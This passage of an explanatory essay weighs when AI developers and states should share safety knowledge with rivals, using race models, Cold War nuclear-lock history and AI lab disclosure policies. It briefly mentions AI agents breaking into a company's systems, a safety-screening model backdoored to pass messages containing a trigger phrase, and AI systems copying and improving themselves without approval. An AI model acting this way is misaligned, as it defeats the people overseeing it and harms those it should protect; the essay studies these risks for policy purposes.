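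Restrictions can also keep out defenders. US authorities blocked access to Mythos 5 over national security concerns and allowed only limited access in late June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that Anthropic was then restoring it to selected organisations.

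Foreign institutions had a harder time getting access to Mythos. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had refused the model to EU regulators, while three Japanese banks reportedly received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If so, diplomacy may have mattered as much as the ability to use the model safely. European banks were meanwhile discussing a similar model with the French company Mistral, which suggests that defenders who are refused a model can turn to another supplier.

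The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't get 5.1 either, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The institute studies models to make them safer, so leaving it out may harm safety more than it protects against misuse.

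Any head start for defenders may be short. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to soon be about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Once attackers have such models, restricting the original models will protect few people. By then, a company that got early access will have had time to repair its software, but one that spent three months negotiating for access may not have.

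## Why a leader might keep safety knowledge from a rival

Companies and states may also want to keep safety knowledge from a rival that has no wish to poison anyone or break into anything. They fear that the rival will use it to catch up. The argument for withholding has four premises:

1. The safety knowledge has a capability spillover.
2. The rival gains more from it than the leader does.
3. This relative gain harms the leader.
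4. The harm is greater than the benefit to the leader of having a safer rival.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. A leader who accepts the first three should still share the knowledge if it values a safer rival enough.

### Does the rival gain more?

The first premise is true of only some safety knowledge. RLHF made models much more useful, but researchers can improve anomaly detection with hardly any gain in general capabilities. Even a finding that doesn't improve capabilities can strengthen a rival because, as Guest and colleagues point out, developers use a system more widely once its risks are lower. For example, if an army's drones stop attacking its own troops, the army can start using them and becomes stronger, even if the drones are no better at hitting the enemy.

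If the first premise is true, the second is almost always true at the moment of sharing, because the leader already has the knowledge. Alder, for example, already knew how to flag uncertain X-rays when it told Birch and everyone else. How much Birch's gain matters depends on how long Birch would have needed to find the method itself. If Birch would have needed three months, Alder gave up three months of a wider lead. Birch may also lack the engineers or computers to use the method, or it may improve the method and publish the improvement, which would benefit Alder.

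Bucknall and colleagues note that a rival in a joint project may benefit from the knowledge and resources its partners provide for the work, as well as from the findings.

### Does the leader lose by it?

A rival can gain without the leader losing. If Birch sold its software only in countries where Alder did no business, Alder could publish without losing customers. Between states, whether one's gain harms the other depends largely on how likely they are to fight.

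Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, built a mathematical model of when an advanced country would refuse to share technology with a less advanced one. They had in mind dual-use technology in general, not AI safety. Each country divides its resources between consumer goods and weapons. In peacetime it keeps its own goods. In a conflict, the two countries compete for all the goods, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons:

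expected goods = (chance of peace × own goods) + (chance of conflict × share of weapons × both countries' goods)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace and conflict are equally likely. The leader has 100 units of goods and 20 of weapons, and the laggard has 40 of goods and 20 of weapons. The leader can expect to end up with 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 140 = 85 units of goods. It then shares a technology that lets the laggard produce 20 more units. If all 20 are goods, the leader's expected goods rise to 90, because there is more to win in a conflict. If 10 of them are weapons, the leader's share of the weapons, and so its chance of winning, falls from 50% to 40%, and its expected goods fall to 80. In the full model, the leader would also change how much it spends on weapons.

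Camacho and colleagues found that the leader is more likely to block a transfer when the technological gap is large, when conflict is likely, and when the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. Partial absorption makes blocking more likely even though the laggard learns less, probably because a country still far behind puts more of its gain into weapons, whereas one that catches up produces many more goods.

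Camacho and colleagues also examined cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Between countries in conflict, fewer patents went from leaders to laggards than in other directions. The same was true where the gap was larger and where the laggard was less able to absorb technology. This fits the theory, but sanctions can discourage companies from filing patents in a country even when no one has decided to protect a lead.

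In this model, neither country objects to sharing if war is impossible. This helps explain premise 3, which is much more plausible between the United States and China than between the United States and Canada. But the model excludes accidents, so the leader has no reason to want a safer rival.

### Weighing a safer rival against a stronger one

Suppose a leader knows how to prevent a certain kind of AI accident and its rival does not. Sharing the method would cut the chance of a disaster that hurts both of them from 10% to 4%. The leader would lose 1,000 in the disaster, so the cut is worth 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 to it. But sharing would also add 5 percentage points to the chance that the rival overtakes the leader. If the leader would lose 400 by being overtaken, the expected loss from sharing is 0.05 × 400 = 20, and the leader should share. If it would lose 2,000, the expected loss is 100, and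 it should withhold the method.

| Situation | Benefit of sharing | Cost of sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken costs 400 | 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Share |
| Being overtaken costs 2,000 | 60 | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 | Withhold |
| It costs 2,000, but the rival would soon have gained most of the capability anyway, so the chance rises by only 1 point | 60 | 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 | Share |
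| It costs 400, but the rival uses mainly the parts that improve its product, so the chance of disaster falls by only 1 point | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 20 | Withhold |
| It costs 400, but sharing also reveals secrets worth 50 | 60 | 20 + 50 = 70 | Withhold |

With the original probabilities, the leader should share unless its loss from being overtaken would exceed 1,200. To justify withholding, it would have to consider being overtaken worse than the disaster. A government might think this if it expected the rival to use its lead for conquest. It is harder to see why a company would, if the disaster could kill its customers and staff. In general, a leader who considers the disaster at least as bad as being overtaken should withhold only if sharing increases the chance of being overtaken more than it reduces the chance of disaster.

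Nobody can measure these chances well, and an official who already wants to keep the method secret can easily find numbers that support secrecy. The leader's calculation also leaves out everyone else, so withholding can be bad for the world even when it is sensible for the leader. If other countries would lose 5,000 in the disaster, sharing is worth 300 to them, far more than the 40 that the leader gains by withholding in the second row. They may also care who wins the race.

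### What else the rival learns

The secrets in the last row of the table may have little to do with the safety method. To explain why a method stops a model from deceiving people, engineers may have to describe how they trained the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who visit a data centre to check how much computing power it has and also learn about its security systems. They suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without approval, provided it lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. The United States could describe early nuclear locks to the Soviet Union partly because they were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

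A leader can sometimes avoid this disadvantage by sharing a method without the records of how it was developed. The rival then has less reason to believe that the method works, and may not use it.

Safety knowledge can also show a rival how far ahead the leader is. A report on how a model resisted attempts to misuse it, for example, may describe what the model could have done otherwise. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how such information affects a race between two states for a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety:

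performance = capability − safety

chance that A wins = e^(m × A's performance) / (e^(m × A's performance) + e^(m × B's performance))

Safety is the probability that the winner can use the technology without a disaster. The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead matters. If A's performance is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50. A disaster is equally bad for both states. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the enmity, which measures how much a state minds the other's victory.

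When the states know each other's capability, a wide gap makes the race safer. The laggard has little hope of winning, so the leader can afford to be careful. A narrow gap makes both of them cut safety. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's choice is simple:

leader's safety = gap in capability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With a gap of only 0.09, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a gap of 0.9 or more, it takes no risk.

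States that know only their own capability cannot adjust to the gap between themselves and their rivals. Whether secrecy is safer overall depends on how decisive the race is (m). In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, secrecy was safer when m was above about 6, and openness was safer below that. A leader that knows it is far ahead may therefore make the race safer by revealing its lead, while one with a narrow lead in a decisive race has a reason other than capability spillover to keep quiet.

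Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. But when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of his missile factories in 1957, the United States believed it was far behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this case by saying that the Soviet Union had not proved its claims, so its capability was still private. They may be right, but they chose only one case for each combination of gap and openness, and almost any theory could fit so few cases.

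They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then neglect safety more, because each side's caution reduces only its own performance but protects both. A safety method that barely reduces performance would be especially valuable in such a race, and a leader would have more reason to share it with its rival.

### When safer technology leads to greater risks

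Even the benefit of sharing a safety method is uncertain, because the rival may respond by taking bigger risks, an effect called risk compensation. A cyclist who rides faster because she has bought a helmet loses some of its protection, though usually not all of it.

Suppose that a developer can choose between two AI systems. It would gain 10 from the modest system, which has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and 20 from the powerful one, which has a 20% chance. The developer would lose 100 in a disaster. The expected value of the modest system is therefore 10 − 2 = 8 and that of the powerful one is 20 − 20 = 0, so the developer chooses the modest system. Now suppose that someone finds a way to make the powerful system safer.

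| Disaster risk of the powerful system | Its value to the developer | Developer's choice | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 − 20 = 0 | Modest system | 2% |
| 10% | 20 − 10 = 10 | Powerful system | 10% |
| 1% | 20 − 1 = 19 | Powerful system | 1% |

The developer switches to the powerful system when that system's risk falls below 12%. Halving the system's risk from 20% to 10% therefore raises the actual risk from 2% to 10%. Any other improvement that leaves the system's risk between 2% and 12% also increases the actual risk, but cutting it to 1% makes everyone safer.

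The developer's choice is rational, since a gain of 20 with a 10% risk leaves it better off than before, but other people may not be. Suppose the disaster would also cause them a loss of 300. The total loss is then 400, and the powerful system is good for society as a whole only if its risk is below 5%. If the risk is between 5% and 12%, the developer uses the system even though it does more harm than good. Guest and colleagues call this range a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to use but not safe enough for society. One remedy they suggest is to let regulators block particular systems, but this is hard to apply to rival states, which have no common regulator.

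Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper, studied risk compensation in a race between two states. The first to deploy a certain technology successfully wins a lasting advantage. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge, and in every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Both states can see each other's level. They then decide at the same moment whether to wait or to deploy, and which version to use:

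- The most powerful version that a state knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning, but also carries the highest risk of disaster.
- A version one level below that is safer but less likely to win.
- A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, both get −1. Because e is always less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

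In one example, the enmity was 0.3 and one state was a level ahead. When the most powerful version had a disaster risk of more than about 20%, both states waited, and if the laggard caught up, both used the safer version. When the risk was below about 17%, they always used the most powerful version they had. A safety discovery that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make both states reckless and a disaster more likely.

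At an enmity of 0.6, the states accepted more danger before they turned cautious. Hostile rivals are more likely to be using their riskiest technology already, and once they are, a safety discovery cannot lead them to use anything riskier. Stafford and colleagues therefore found that safety discoveries reduce risk more reliably when enmity is high. Between friendlier rivals, a discovery has to be more effective to reduce risk. Lower enmity itself never increased the risk.

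High enmity makes the third and fourth premises of the argument for withholding more plausible, since being overtaken by an enemy is worse than being overtaken by a friend. But high enmity also makes it more likely that the knowledge would make the enemy safer. A leader may therefore have the strongest reasons both to share knowledge with a rival and to withhold it when that rival is hostile.

The game differs slightly from a leader's decision about sharing. In the game, a safety discovery lowers the risk for both states at once, but a leader that shares a method it already uses lowers only the rival's risk. Stafford and colleagues also focused on the safest outcome whenever the game had several, so real states could do worse.

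Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to build an interactive version of a related race model, is less worried that a safety method would increase total risk. This can happen in its model, but it considers the outcome highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how the method works and how the race is decided. More often, risk compensation takes away some or all of the benefit. The examples above may exaggerate the danger because the developer and the states have only a few versions to choose from. With intermediate versions available, a small safety gain might lead to a small increase in power rather than a large one. Modeling Cooperation agrees, however, that a small improvement is most likely to backfire when companies are already fairly careful.

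### Rivals that are falling behind

Sharing may also change how a rival behaves by moving it closer to the leader. Stafford and colleagues found that this can make a race safer or more dangerous. A rival with no real chance of winning tends to wait. If it gets close enough to win, but only by using technology it barely understands, it may take that risk. If it catches up completely, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and may become more careful.

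The laggard gambles only if enmity is high and the less advanced version works fairly well. Under certain conditions, it gambles when the product of enmity and that version's effectiveness exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, an enmity of 0.8 and an effectiveness of 0.5 give 0.4, so the laggard gambles. If enmity falls to 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the laggard waits. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying sooner, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

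A safety method that also adds a little to a rival's capabilities could therefore make a hopeless rival reckless, while one that adds more might make a reckless rival careful. A leader would need to know the rival's position very well to use this. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

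*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether people take more risks when they are behind. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

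Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. This pattern appeared in every version of the analysis.

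The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two fullest analyses. In the other, the effect was slightly smaller and could easily have been due to chance. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment doesn't show how people would act if an accident could hurt both sides.

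The stronger result about opponents may matter more to a leader. If rivals copy a leader's recklessness, cutting corners could undo much of the good the leader does by sharing safety methods.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

The argument for withholding treats a rival's gain from shared knowledge as a harm to the leader. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager treat that gain as something the leader can trade. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear energy. They note that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only nine have, but they acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that some critics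 think civilian help has spread weapons technology.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is hard to make work, though it might seem simpler than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the payments come in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer compete. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

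The deal works only if the knowledge helps the laggard, which premise 2 presents as a danger. Knowledge that didn't help the laggard would neither persuade it to hold back nor keep it in a position to race. A pure safety method may therefore be a poor thing to trade. The leader may also find it hard to threaten to withhold such a method, because the rival's accidents would harm the leader too.

The gap between the leader and the laggard also matters. When minor advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When minor advances are worth more and the final prize is also large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

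Stafford and Trager found that such deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They also think a leader would often find it hard to hide discoveries while profiting from them, because it would have to put them into products. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot than for a secret weapon. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. The laggard would waste less effort rediscovering things and could avoid mistakes the leader already made. But the paper does not model spending on safety, so it supports sharing technology in return for restraint more directly than sharing safety knowledge.

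Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a much more open arrangement. In this mathematical model, three AI companies race from systems that can automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the companies' research would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

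The companies race mainly because the first to arrive is most likely to win a commercial prize. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. But if every company published its capability findings at once, all would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. None could get ahead, and each company's research would increase the danger from its own systems as well as everyone else's. On this account, sharing only safety methods leaves the main reason for racing in place.

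Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities. But a leader would give up much more by being fully open than by sharing a safety method. The companies Gan describes are alike, so none of them has a lead to lose. A real leader would lose its lead immediately, and its published findings would also reach foreign rivals that had promised nothing in return.

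## What the United States shared and withheld in nuclear weapons safety

During the Cold War, the United States had to decide whether to help its enemies prevent nuclear accidents. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by mistake, someone might have taken the explosion for an attack and started a war. But the Americans who knew how to prevent such accidents worked in the same laboratories as the people who designed American bombs, and much of what they knew was secret. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines four decisions between 1961 and 2007, in which the United States shared this knowledge twice and withheld it twice.

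### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. It protects against thieves, rogue officers and allies who might act on their own. By one account, American inspectors in Europe found an allied aircraft ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

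The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

The earliest PAL was a three-digit combination lock with 1,000 possible codes. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in less than three hours. A later PAL had 12 digits, which would take more than 300,000 years at the same speed. It also disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

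A thief could wire around early permissive action links (PALs) fairly easily, without the code, because engineers had simply attached them to a weapon's electrical circuits. Engineers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon and designed it so that tampering would permanently disable the weapon. They wanted the lock to defeat even someone with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. This kind of lock has to fit the particular warhead, so it is hard to explain fully without also explaining the warhead.

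An environmental sensing device (ESD) protects against accidents by preventing a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of a normal flight. A missile warhead, for example, should accelerate hard, fall freely for a while and then slow down. A warhead that falls off a truck does not go through this sequence. Simple devices use an accelerometer or a barometer to operate a switch.

Even a good sensor is little use if an accident can bypass it. Some older safety switches ran on an aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, so a loose wire in a crash could arm the weapon. Newer designs use "strong links", switches that respond only to a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One needs a coded signal from the crew and another needs a signal that the weapon is on the right flight path. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, and the failures are independent,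 then:

chance that both fail = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A fire could destroy both switches at once, which would make this calculation far too optimistic. Engineers therefore add "weak links", essential parts that fail at a fairly low temperature. Their failure should disable the weapon before the fire destroys the strong links.

Some safety features are part of the explosive design. A warhead is "one-point safe" if setting off its conventional explosive at any single point causes no significant nuclear explosion. This depends on how the explosive fits around the nuclear material, which is one of the details weapons laboratories most want to keep secret.

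### Four decisions

| Country | Period | Technology | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Older explanations of such decisions focus on what the United States stood to lose by helping. Helping a country secure its nuclear weapons might look like approval of them and encourage other countries to build their own. The country might also deploy its weapons more boldly once they were safer, an effect known as risk compensation. A president who helped an enemy secure its weapons could also expect political opposition at home.

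Ding accepts that these concerns exist, but he concludes from interviews and archives that US officials judged sharing worthwhile in all four cases. If he is right, doubts about the value of sharing cannot explain why they shared in only two. He attributes the difference to some technologies being much harder to share than others.

A basic PAL is easy to describe. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans were putting coded switches in their weapons, they could design their own without visiting an American laboratory or letting Americans into theirs. The United States could therefore share information about PALs around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when the two governments trusted each other very little. The United States was only beginning to install the locks itself. During the crisis, its missiles in Turkey had none, and American commanders had orders to destroy them rather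 than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission.

Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. For instance, an engineer may have learned from years of failed prototypes which part of a lock to test first, but not think to put this in a manual. Ding argues that engineers from the two countries need to cooperate long enough to trust each other before they can share this know-how without revealing the warhead secrets that surround it.

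Distrust also makes it harder to share finished safety devices or the knowledge to build them. Pakistani officials feared that American technology might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. This was a reasonable worry, since some American PALs accept a code that disables the weapon. Pakistan could have avoided this danger by building its own locks with American advice. But its engineers would then have needed more of the know-how, and the Americans might have learned a good deal about Pakistani warheads from their questions.

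American and Russian engineers had more opportunity to build trust. Hecker first visited Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992, when he was director of Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had recently broken up (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). The Russian laboratories were short of money, and the United States feared for the security of their weapons and nuclear material. Scientists from the two countries began working together directly. Hecker considers basic science the best place to start, and found that it could lead to cooperation on more sensitive subjects.

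This sequence fits Ding's explanation well, but Russia differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 45 or 46 by China. Hecker describes the Americans and Russians as peers, whereas China had more to learn. Russia would therefore have gained less from any leaked American secret. The collapse of the Soviet state also made the danger there unusually urgent. A leader who weighed the benefits of sharing against the rival's likely gain could have reached the same decisions about Russia and China without considering tacit knowledge.

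### Why China did not get help with its warheads

Hecker's memoir supports Ding on the importance of trust, but it portrays the United States as less willing to share than Ding does. In the early 1980s, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He had left Los Alamos and went as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

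Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Ding quotes him as saying that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this". The legal objection was also doubtful. The treaty forbids helping states that it classes as non-nuclear to acquire nuclear weapons, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan first tested in 1998, too late to count as one, so the objection was stronger in its case.

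The refusal came several years before the period Ding studied, so it does not contradict his findings for the 1990s. But it suggests that a government may refuse before its engineers can find out how much they could safely explain. Hecker does not say what kind of PAL the Chinese wanted. If a description of a simple one would have been enough, the United States refused China something similar to what it had given the Soviet Union 20 years earlier.

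By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought China relied mainly on careful procedures to prevent accidents. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and the newer explosives that are less likely to go off in a fire or crash. Chinese weapons scientists told him they were particularly interested in working on weapons safety. He recommended a programme that would include weapons safety, basic science and better protection of nuclear material.

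Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, supported him. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, which are measures to keep nuclear material from being stolen or diverted to weapons. Officials from six government bodies supervised the scientists' contacts. Hecker says that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. As a result, he and his colleagues lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

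Ding and Hecker may both be right. An official can believe that safer Chinese warheads would be good for the United States and still refuse to let American weapons designers spend months with their Chinese counterparts. When the technology is complex, refusing that contact means refusing to help, because there is no other way to pass on the know-how. The political fears in the older explanations therefore affect whether the trust in Ding's explanation can develop.

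A political scandal ended even the limited programme. In 1999, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying and that the secrets had probably helped China, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended properly assessing scientific contacts before giving them up, because they could improve the safety and control of nuclear weapons. Hecker says that the government, especially Congress, ignored this advice.

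Both sides later tried to resume the work. A Chinese general insisted that the Americans first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration was willing to call it legal, but its officials could not agree that it had been beneficial. The Americans never sent the letter in the form he wanted, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their programme.

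### What China learned anyway

The United States shared a great deal with China about protecting nuclear material, which it could do without explaining how a warhead works. In June 1998, American and Chinese scientists demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016.

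Hecker believes China's military sites also benefited, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. But he acknowledges that the Americans are unsure how much the military adopted, since they lost direct contact with it. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

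Withholding warhead safety technology may not have stopped China from getting it. In 1994, Hecker's team thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992 and still were in 2020. Their published work covers a lot of science relevant to nuclear weapons, but Hecker found little in it about security, safeguards or safety. If American refusals encouraged China to rely more on Russia, the United States may have lost influence over what the Chinese laboratories worked on and the ability to see what they were doing.

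The worry that safety cooperation would strengthen China was still reasonable. Hecker thinks Chinese scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, organised research and connected it with universities. They later rebuilt their own weapons laboratories partly on the American model. They learned most of this from open publications, university study and years of ordinary scientific contact, and Hecker does not claim that the safety programme caused the changes. But sharing complex safety technology requires long cooperation between engineers, which can also pass on general research skills.

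China's last nuclear tests show how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, China tested a device at its desert site. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang, a Harvard scholar, who found that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, which eventually allowed China to put several on one missile. China also made progress on safety, and said that a test in July 1996 showed it could use less sensitive explosives. The test series led to warheads that were smaller, lighter and safer.

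The Americans also gained from these contacts. Agnew brought home rock samples from the test site, which Los Alamos analysed to help interpret seismic signals from Chinese explosions. Of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990, three worked on foreign intelligence. China gave them remarkable access, though it had good reason to refuse, just as Pakistan had reason to worry about American locks.

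### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ding and some US officials have drawn on this history when considering how to share AI safety methods with rivals. The case for sharing PALs was unusually strong because a lock adds nothing to a bomb's explosive power. RLHF made language models much more useful as well as better behaved. If an AI leader shared such a method with a rival, it would be more like giving the rival a safer, lighter warhead than giving it a lock.

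Even PALs had some military value. American commanders resisted them for years, and accepted them partly because the locks would let them spread weapons over more places in a crisis without losing control of them, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy. Soviet commanders could have used the locks in the same way. Sharing them could therefore have given the Soviet Union some military advantage, though probably a small one compared with the benefit of preventing an unauthorised launch.

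AI software is easier to copy than a nuclear lock. Suppose a pharmacy's engineers write a program that checks each dose in a chatbot's answer against a reference table. They could send it to a competitor in seconds, and the competitor could read the code to make sure it did nothing else. Russian or Pakistani engineers who received a lock would still have had to fit it into their own warheads. Tacit knowledge should therefore be less of an obstacle for simple AI tools than it was for PALs.

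A safety tool that is itself a trained model is harder to trust. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, which nobody can yet read the way an engineer reads a short program. A model that screens messages for dangerous requests could have been trained to let through those that contain a particular phrase. A state that received such a model from a rival might have the same fear as Pakistan and prefer to train its own.

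It would then need training know-how, which may be as hard to pass on as the know-how behind a complex PAL. A published paper can describe the method and the final settings but may leave out the dozens of failed runs and how the researchers recognised a bad one.

AI safety methods, like PALs, vary in how deeply they are built into a system. The pharmacy's dose checker sits outside the chatbot, much as the first locks sat outside a weapon's circuits, and its owner can explain it without describing the model's training. Training a model to refuse a poisoner's requests, however he words them, is more like building the lock into the warhead. This training may be harder to get around, but engineers who explain it will probably have to reveal more about how they built the model.

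## What AI companies and governments share and hold back

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to align very powerful AI, announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Under the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy described in its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI would release results only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

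MIRI held back research partly because it feared the results could also advance AI capabilities. It worked on what it called deconfusion, which means turning a vague question about intelligence into one that researchers can state precisely. It could not predict where a clearer theory would lead. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of errors in a computer's calculations. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI would want to share such a result widely. But the theory might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of programs that recognise cats in photographs. It can take years to find out what an insight makes possible, so MIRI wanted to be able to wait before publishing.

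MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, of which three are clearly harmless, six are probably harmless and one is dangerous. If she expects to publish whatever she works on, she may explore only the three clearly harmless ones. In private, she can explore all ten and decide later what to release. MIRI's only evidence for this benefit was its own staff's impressions. It acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, but thought its half-finished ideas were of little use to most people and took a long time to explain.

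MIRI withheld research because it worried that publishing might speed up AI progress in general, not because it wanted to stay ahead of a rival. It thought this mattered less if existing methods were already close to producing very powerful AI, since its theory would then have little time to influence them. AI has since advanced mainly through larger neural networks, which were not MIRI's focus, so its theory might have added little to capabilities, though outsiders cannot judge results they haven't seen. By 2024, MIRI was turning to policy and outreach. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed fast enough.

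### Anthropic's research and OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In 2023, Anthropic similarly said that it generally did not publish its capability research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, presumably because a demonstration can encourage competitors even if nobody explains the method.

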